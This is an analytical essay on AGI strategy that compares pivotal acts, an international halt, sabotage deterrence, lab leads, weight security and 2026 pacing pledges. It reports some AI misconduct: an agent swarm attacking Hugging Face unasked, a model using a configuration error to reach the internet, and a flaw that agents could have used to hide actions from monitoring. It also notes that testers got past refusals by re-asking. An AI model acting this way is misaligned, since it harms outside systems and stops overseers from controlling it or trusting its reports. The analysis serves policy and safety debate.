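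A lead is useful here too. If the United States is well ahead, it can stop on its own and use the time to negotiate and develop ways to check on other countries. Stopping first would also require a sacrifice, which would make it a believable sign that the United States takes the danger seriously. If its lead is small, it has to stop at the same time as China. In either case, the United States uses its lead to gain time for diplomacy, not to disable anybody.

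Enforcement would focus mostly on chips. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors can find and count these chips when they are together in large numbers. Governments would locate the data centres and check what the chips were doing, for example by monitoring their power use or adding hardware that reports on the work without revealing private data. Safe uses, such as narrow AI systems for medicine, could continue.

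Enforcing a halt gets harder over time, because better algorithms need fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. After ten years of a halt, the same run would take about ten chips, and inspectors would have to find hardware small enough to fit in a cupboard. The decline might be slower, since Barnett and Scher point out that progress could become harder for outlaws who lack money, colleagues and equipment. But a limit on chips won't work for decades unless governments also slow down research on algorithms.

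Restricting research would be closure on a far larger scale than Yudkowsky asked of any project. Barnett and Scher look for precedents in laws such as the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the US government keep patent applications secret, and in programmes that gave former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology. They say there has been very little work on controls other than chip restrictions and security. They also want existing model weights secured against even the best-equipped states, because a stolen model would make a halt harder to enforce.

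In November 2025, the same team published a draft international agreement along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks chips to enforce the limits. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

Yudkowsky's questions about command still apply under a halt, but to a treaty organisation instead of a company's board. Someone must decide when to press the switch, knowing that a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision could be fatal, and must keep the switch away from governments that would use it to control their citizens or hold down other countries. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under a halt and high under a US national project. They think many countries enforcing the same rules on one another are less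 likely to become tyrannical than one country with an overwhelming advantage. That seems right, but a medium risk isn't very reassuring for an arrangement that may last decades.

The project standards could also become relevant again. Barnett and Scher suggest that the world might eventually allow one highly secure, closely monitored AGI project, run as an international scientific collaboration like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. On what precautions it should take, they cite a 2022 work by Yudkowsky. Without rivals, such a project wouldn't need a lead, but it would need nearly everything else on his list.

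### Whether states would cheat

A halt raises the question Yudkowsky put to Critch about violence against countries that refuse monitoring. MIRI wants the agreement to have "actual teeth", which in the end means force. Barnett and Scher leave the details to governments, but expect them to start with inspections and increase the pressure in steps. In the worst case, somebody has to disable another country's data centre, much as in a pivotal act. But governments would do it under rules they had already agreed on, and they wouldn't need an AGI, so no trusted laboratory would have to build one first.

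Aschenbrenner thinks no agreement would hold long enough to need enforcing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in the 1980s but kept thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had almost none, either could dominate the other by secretly building a small arsenal. He thinks AI resembles the second case, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. Any government that takes AGI seriously enough to sign a treaty would also see how much it could gain by breaking it.

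The key factor here is breakout time, the time a country needs to get from permitted work to something dangerous. Aschenbrenner assumes it will be short. Barnett and Scher think countries can lengthen it by dismantling data centres and chip factories, and that inspections make cheating easier to notice. Both sides cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships. Barnett and Scher take it as evidence that states can agree to destroy equipment they already have, while Aschenbrenner counts it among cases where disarmament made things less stable.

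Aschenbrenner's argument is more convincing against an agreement signed late, when automated AI researchers already exist and a country could break out with the computers it has left. It is weaker against an earlier agreement, when a country that cheated would still need thousands of chips and months of training, which others might detect. Barnett and Scher largely accept this, since they say countries in the late case might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. Nobody has explained how a country could prove it hadn't kept a copy.

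### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to keep each other in check without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, and the threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. They also want countries to secure their own supplies of AI chips and to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors.

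Barnett and Scher examine a similar arrangement and describe a range of possible attacks. A state might begin by hacking or by corrupting a model's training, and in an extreme case it might destroy data centres or the factories that supply them. Precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and wreck it before the other can break out. Sabotage may also stop working, because victims learn from each successful attack what to defend.

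This arrangement is meant to prevent national projects that seek a decisive lead. The more openly a government says that it intends to win, the more reason its rivals have to attack while they still can. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to disable enemy computing clusters before their owners gain a permanent lead. He proposes guarding the data centres and offering the deal in time. But he wants to wait until it is clear that America will win, and its rivals would have to strike before then.

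Deterrence also conflicts with Yudkowsky's standard for opsec. Barnett and Scher say AGI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch their progress and sabotage them. If an American laboratory met Yudkowsky's standard, China could no longer see what was happening inside and might assume the worst.

Weaker security is a dangerous way to reassure a rival, because spies who can watch a system may also be able to copy it. It would be safer to let inspectors confirm how many chips a project uses, and for what kind of work, without giving them the weights. A project could then have strict opsec against theft and still be open to inspection.

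Barnett and Scher think that with enough inspection, and fewer data centres to inspect, mutual sabotage would start to resemble their Off Switch. With threats alone, the United States and China might still rush to build superintelligence for the money, even if each believed the other had given up on dominance, and either could lose control of it.

Inspection would also help a project that wants to use its lead only for safety. Rivals abroad can see that it is ahead, but without inspection they would struggle to tell whether it has stopped for six months to work on alignment or to build weapons.

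## How much lead projects have and what secrecy is worth

Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner both want a careful project to be two years ahead. A pivotal act would use that time for two jobs in a row. The project first has to make its system safe enough to use, and then has to use it before a careless rival builds something just as dangerous. Let L be the project's lead over that rival, S the time it needs for safety work, and A the time it needs to carry out the act. The plan works only if

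L > S + A

In Yudkowsky's document, an adequate project has a lead (L) of 24 months and needs at least 12 months for safety (S), which leaves at most a year for the act. The document's opening summary requires a lead of only "1+ year". A project with a lead of just one year would spend all of it on safety and have no time left for the act.

Suppose the lead is only four months. The rival catches up while the project still has eight months of safety work to do and hasn't started on the act. Perfect secrecy from that point on would at best preserve the four-month lead.

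S is the least certain of these numbers. Yudkowsky guessed it in 2017, as part of the scenario he thought most likely. A four-month lead would leave a month for the act if safety work took only three months, but even a two-year lead would be too short if it took three years. A short lead is therefore most worrying for people who think alignment is hard, and they are mostly the same people who think somebody has to carry out a pivotal act.

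### How far ahead the leaders are

Nobody can measure a lead in AGI before AGI exists, but several groups measure how far some current models are behind others. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

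For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The same method had given a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The test makes it easy for an open-weight model to count as having caught up. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open-weight model passed if it scored higher than the model it was compared with in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required its actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

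The leading laboratory's nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory, which may be much less than four months behind. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model had stayed there for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

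That figure makes the race look closer than it is, because the new leading model sometimes comes from the same laboratory as the old one. In Epoch's May table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led for seven weeks in spring 2026 before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it. Some changes are also too small to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex in the May table and slightly behind it in a later edition.

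For a national project like Aschenbrenner's, the gap between countries matters more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A seven-month lead would just cover the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need, but a four-month lead would not.

General ability may also be the wrong thing to compare if the danger comes from one particular skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

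The researchers also tested the models on simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It trusted the network results less because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders responding to the attacks, so they were easier targets than a well-protected company.

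The newest estimate is a little longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index (*Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch's work on the subject). In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These results don't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

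The last column of the table applies Yudkowsky's minimum of a year for safety work to each lag.

| Comparison | Source | Lag | Time left for an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | 6 to 8 months short |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, 14 at most | 5 months short on average, 2 months to spare at most |
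| Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months | 5 to 8 months short |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months short |
| Leading model and the next to replace it | The Decoder | About 7 weeks | More than 10 months short |

Only China's widest lag would have left any time to act. No typical lag comes close to the two years that Yudkowsky calls adequate.

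### What a lag between products leaves out

The lags between products measure how long it takes to match an existing system on well-known benchmarks, which is different from a lead in AGI. If AGI depends on an idea that only one laboratory has, that laboratory could be three years ahead on AGI while leading the index by only seven weeks. A laboratory without the idea could also lead the index.

Leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best work, according to Epoch, which includes only models with enough public results to score. Epoch's tables list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, as unreleased and without a score. If a laboratory has a model six months ahead of anything it sells, its real lead over open-weight developers could be ten months instead of four. We can infer less from this about the gap between closed laboratories, because a laboratory's closest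 competitors may also be holding models back.

Epoch gives another reason its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. AISI's estimate may be slightly too high, since its researchers didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

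Leads may grow once AI does more of the research, because a laboratory with the best models and the most computing power can put more of them to work building the next one. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI describes the present effect as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expects that to change within a few years. A four-month lead at the start of Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion might then be worth far more than a four-month lead today.

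These figures don't rule out a long lead in AGI. But the record since GPT-4 gives no reason to expect a two-year lead, so anyone who plans on one needs a different reason.

Yudkowsky would probably answer that the lags are short because laboratories are bad at keeping secrets. He complained in 2017 that Elon Musk, then on OpenAI's board, had started a fad for openness just when DeepMind was trying to build an adequate lead. Better secrecy would greatly help a project planning a pivotal act if it could lengthen the lag from four months to two years, but whether it could depends on how rivals catch up.

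### How a lead leaks without a theft

Researchers who leave a project can take its lead with them. Ofer, commenting on Yudkowsky's document, pointed out that even a project with adequate closure and excellent opsec can lose researchers to a competitor or see them start their own AGI company. Yudkowsky's six dimensions don't really address this, since guarding a server room doesn't stop former employees from using what they remember. Yudkowsky also says in the document that to get a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would probably start by moving the researchers who passed screening into a new organisation. That might have produced a more careful project, but OpenAI would have seen it as the kind of leak Ofer describes.

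Researchers also publish, gossip and work things out from hints. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch suggests that a breakthrough may help rivals simply by showing that something is possible, and a project can't hide that if it sells the result.

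Other researchers may also make the same discovery independently. Yudkowsky describes laboratories where people tell anyone who wants to keep an idea quiet that "someone else will probably publish a similar idea 6 months later". He presents this as an excuse for pressing colleagues into publishing, and it can be one. But if it is true, and each secret lasts six months, a project that keeps making discoveries could stay about six months ahead indefinitely, but could never get two years ahead through secrecy.

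A rival can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a smaller model trained on its output scored 72.6%. The smallest scored only 28.9%, so there are limits to how far a developer can shrink a model this way.

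Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the best models' general abilities with several times less computing power. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a stronger model's output sometimes makes the model trained on it worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case.

An ordinary customer can cause this leak, without any theft or disloyal employee. A project that never sold access to its best system would avoid it, but most laboratories fund their research by selling access. A commercial developer could adopt all of Yudkowsky's closure rules and still give away part of its lead through its product.

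### How much of a lead consists of secrets

Closing these leaks would lengthen the lead only to the extent that the lead comes from knowledge. Epoch thinks computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, combined. Even a rival that instantly understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep making progress in the meantime. Rich laboratories also learn from poor ones by reading what they publish and hiring their staff.

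The value of a leaked idea can be estimated roughly from how fast algorithms improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if a laboratory's methods are t months ahead, a rival who doesn't know them needs 2^(t/8) times as much computing power to match its performance.

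For a laboratory four months ahead, that comes to a factor of about 1.4. If all its methods leaked, a rival could save roughly 30% of its computing power, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap in hardware. For a laboratory 24 months ahead, the factor is eight, and a complete leak would nearly close that gap. Secrecy about methods is therefore worth much more to a project that already has a long lead than to one relying on secrecy to gain a lead.

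The calculation uses an average, but some ideas are worth far more. RAND also warns that some could make dangerous capabilities easier to reach, which savings in computing power don't measure. Yudkowsky's estimate is more alarming. He thought leaked ideas would save a rival nine-tenths of the labour. If two years of work shrank in proportion, the rival would need about ten weeks, plus about three months to train the system. But even on his figures, a leak could shorten a project's lead by close to two years only if its ideas were two years ahead.

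Better closure might add some months to the lags in the table, but it seems unlikely to add the further year and a half that an adequate project would need, especially against other closed laboratories with similar computing power.

### Why stolen weights stay dangerous

Weights are different because they contain the results of training. A thief who takes them doesn't need the leader's computing power, its methods or three months to train a system, so the leader loses its whole lead on that model in an afternoon.

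The thief also escapes the safeguards. AISI explains why in its discussion of open-weight models. Developers of closed models can watch how people use them, block dangerous requests with separate programs, ban users and withdraw a model, but only while they control access to it. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often easily undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

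AISI was writing about models that developers release on purpose, but a stolen copy has the same weakness. Fewer people would have the stolen copy, at least at first, but the theft might go unnoticed, whereas the public would know what an open-weight model can do.

By 2026 this worry applied to existing systems too. In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the level above High in its framework for dangerous abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. That restriction works only while OpenAI controls the weights, because a criminal group or foreign agency with its own copy could use the full capabilities too.

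OpenAI would need to prevent theft of the model even if nobody ever considered disabling a rival's computers. While only the developer and its chosen testers can use such a model, hospitals, banks and software companies have time to repair the weaknesses it can find. AISI values the gap between closed and open-weight models for this reason, and a theft would eliminate that gap for the thief.

However, if open-weight models reach the same level four to seven months later, guarding one model's weights delays a determined attacker by only about that long. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had already turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Securing weights is still worthwhile if defenders need half a year to prepare for a model. But half a year would not be enough for a system that could kill everyone, and governments would also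 have to stop developers from releasing an equivalent.

### RAND's five levels of security

How much protection model weights need depends on who wants to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. These levels can be compared only approximately with Yudkowsky's opsec grades, since he wrote those grades seven years earlier.

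| Level | What it should withstand | Nearest grade in Yudkowsky's document |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Improving |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target | Improving |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Between improving and adequate |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Adequate |
| SL5 | The same states when the theft is a top priority | Excellent |

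Yudkowsky's adequate grade is close to SL4 because it rules out only routine theft by major governments. He was wary of going further, but people who have never endorsed a pivotal act now ask for more than he did. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write out the requirements for SL5. IFP, a think tank, published a proposal by an author of the RAND report for a national effort to reach SL5. The proposal is about American security and doesn't depend on any plan to shut down other projects.

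Developers don't publish the security level (SL) they have reached, as a speaker notes in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights. The speaker adds that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably confine them to data centres in time. Probably no one had reached SL5 by 2026, when its standard was in its first version. Outsiders can't confirm that anyone has reached SL4 either, so a government that wanted to rely on a developer's security would need to inspect it.

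### What to guard and what to publish

RAND's newer report applies the same five levels to ideas, which are much harder to protect than weights. The 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal ideas, many of which involve no hacking. A developer can keep all copies of the weights on a few guarded machines, but ideas are in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and somebody can pass one on in a short conversation or read it off a screen. The experts RAND consulted thought that leaks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker.

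The first two security levels for protecting ideas require little more than good ordinary practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. The third adds programmes to detect disloyal insiders and formal classification of information. To keep ideas from the strongest states, a developer would need isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and conversation. It might also need the government's help and years of preparation.

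RAND doesn't say which ideas deserve this, but it does say that a developer could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas. Without a pivotal act, that looks like a sensible starting point, because weights are easier to protect and losing them does more immediate harm. Strict secrecy about ideas would slow the project's research every day to protect a lead that is already too short for Yudkowsky's purposes.

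Ideas that make models more capable may still warrant more than the second level, particularly if they would give a rival a dangerous ability it couldn't otherwise reach. A project that is going to stop all the others loses little by keeping its safety findings secret, because only that project has to be safe. But if ten projects are going to continue, a method that makes AI systems safer is worth most when all ten have it.

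Yudkowsky's reasoning gives little support for hiding such findings. He wants projects closed because an alignable system will be less capable than a reckless one, so a project needs a lead to make up the difference. Sharing a finding shortens that lead only if it helps someone build AGI sooner. Yet to earn his "adequate" grade, a project must keep all information from everyone who doesn't need it, with no exception for safety findings.

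RAND also recommends dividing up knowledge, which limits what one spy or careless employee can reveal. But a flaw in how two teams' work fits together may go unnoticed if neither can see what the other is doing.

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish at once. The Firefox fixes were meant to protect people, but they became public before users had received them, and an AI could work backwards from each fix to the weakness. Similarly, a laboratory may find a way around the safeguards on its own model and suspect that the same method works on others. It can tell the other developers privately, give them a few weeks to fix the problem and then publish.

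## Whether many actors can reduce the risk in time

A lead of a few months is too short for one project to make its system safe and then stop everyone else, but many actors would not necessarily do better. Christiano hopes that aligned AI systems will convince people of the danger, speed up alignment research and use up the easy gains, while Critch relies mainly on persuading outsiders. Both wrote in 2022, and by December 2026 there was some evidence about whether their expectations were right.

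### Whether a scare brings in outsiders

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow down. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He also thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its successors (recursive self-improvement).

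Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the idea, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could at most withhold new capabilities from the public.

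Wentworth had expected scary demonstrations to do very little, so this counts somewhat in Critch's favour. However, Critch had hoped that influential outsiders with no stake in the company would respond, and the first to respond were the heads of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries instead about the officials who would hold the kill switch. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning those officials. Yudkowsky's demand for trustworthy command applies to both the companies and the officials.

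Governments were less willing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, keep an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's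 AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories met officials two months later, on 3 December, and agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These controls are reasonable and would make a company that had none safer, but none of them requires anyone to train a model more slowly.

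The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, has more power than the accord gives anyone. It opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. But the investigation is about unfair or deceptive practices, so the commission might punish a company for misleading its customers without examining whether the next model is safe to build.

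### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would share their methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also open a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

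A warning channel could help a great deal in an emergency. If an AI escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts attacking American networks, for example, a phone call might stop Washington from mistaking the attack for an act of war. Critch's immune system would need a channel like this before any country could safely switch off another's equipment. But the channel would not limit what either country builds.

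Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails. However, the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the same trip, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would be useful, but it concerns how armies use AI, not what laboratories build.

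Washington had also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the summit, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. Amodei supports both export controls and cooperation, but the two may well conflict. China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind, although it may push harder for an agreement if it expects to lose the race.

### Whether any of it is law

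Some binding law exists. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most powerful models. Neither law limits how fast anyone may improve AI.

Companies can also comply without changing much. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept another for its own use. He expects that xAI or Meta could game any required risk report if they wanted to, and he doesn't exempt Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

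In November 2026, Amodei proposed a stronger federal law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the use of new models to build their successors and make companies meet safety thresholds before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the government could block models that failed the tests. It also quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

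The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help either proposal. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump can veto a bill. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

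| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Effect on the pace by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | OpenAI | OpenAI | 11 days without training its most capable models |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least six weeks for one model |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Nobody outside the companies | None directly |
| White House accord | Six companies, morally | Nobody | None visible |
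| US–China dialogue | Neither country, as far as development goes | Nobody | None visible |
| SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | Developers above certain thresholds | California and the EU | No limit on pace |

So only the companies' own decisions had measurably slowed anything, and the companies can reverse them. The clearest evidence for Critch's view would be a government stopping a training run that the developer wanted to continue. If another incident does far more damage than the one in July and leads only to more promises, Wentworth will have been right.

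### How much time the companies gained

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it searched for security flaws, repaired them and cut off internet access. This is how a pause should work, since OpenAI had a problem to fix and restarted when it thought it had fixed it, but the pause was also very short.

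Anthropic chose a longer delay without an incident to prompt it. It moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

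He has a point about what a developer gives up by waiting. The top model on Epoch's index has typically held that spot for only about seven weeks, so a six-week delay can use up most of a lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, and that OpenAI also continued to release frontier models after the September promises.

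In his September essay, Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The six-week delay is less than an eighth of a year, and it adds that much time only if it holds back the whole field and not just Anthropic.

Anthropic's other measure could matter more in the long run. When the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

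The comparison is good because a repeated wait matters more as research speeds up. Suppose AI automates research so that each generation of models takes half as long to build as the last, starting with 120 days, then 60 and 30. Without any wait, the tenth generation arrives after about 240 days, and every later generation arrives at almost the same moment. With a 14-day wait between generations, the tenth takes about a year. With a 90-day wait, it takes nearly three years, and each further generation still takes at least 90 days, however fast the research becomes.

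This calculation assumes that research stops during each wait. Anthropic's rule keeps only the newest model out of that research, while the company's staff and older models continue it, so the real effect must be much smaller. A developer that doesn't wait could also overtake one that does. Amodei says that today's AI can't yet build its successor without human help, so the rule restrains a process that has only begun.

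In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also explains how one company's restraint might spread. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices led them to choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators suggests that companies copy one another, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that competitors copy the race as well as the safety practices. If Anthropic's practices aren't good enough, spreading them doesn't make up for the extra speed.

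### What embedded evaluators can see

Promises to slow down do little good if nobody can check them. Amodei would model the checks on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. Evaluators inside an AI company could watch how it trains its models, test the finished models, report incidents, and say whether the company follows its own rules.

Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, have had close to employee-level access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. thezvi thinks the laboratories have fallen short of what they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. A project without a pivotal act would have to settle this conflict between closure and outside scrutiny. An evaluator could meet Yudkowsky's standard for closure,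 but only if vetted as strictly as an employee.

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses that a company missed. In a pilot earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

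Unlike a bank supervisor, METR cannot call on a regulator with legal powers. It can only publish what it finds, and only as long as the company lets it in. Evaluators therefore do more to make an agreement between companies possible than to slow any company down. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the same waiting period, evaluators would give each some reason to believe that the other was keeping to it. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Soares had earlier raised the same worry about antitrust law.

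### Whether AI helps alignment as much as it helps the race

Christiano is counting on AI to speed up alignment research as well as the race. Companies have already reported that AI is considerably speeding up the race. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Having AI write code doesn't necessarily speed up progress, since programmers may spend the time they save reviewing it. But Amodei, who can see the results, thinks the whole field has sped up.

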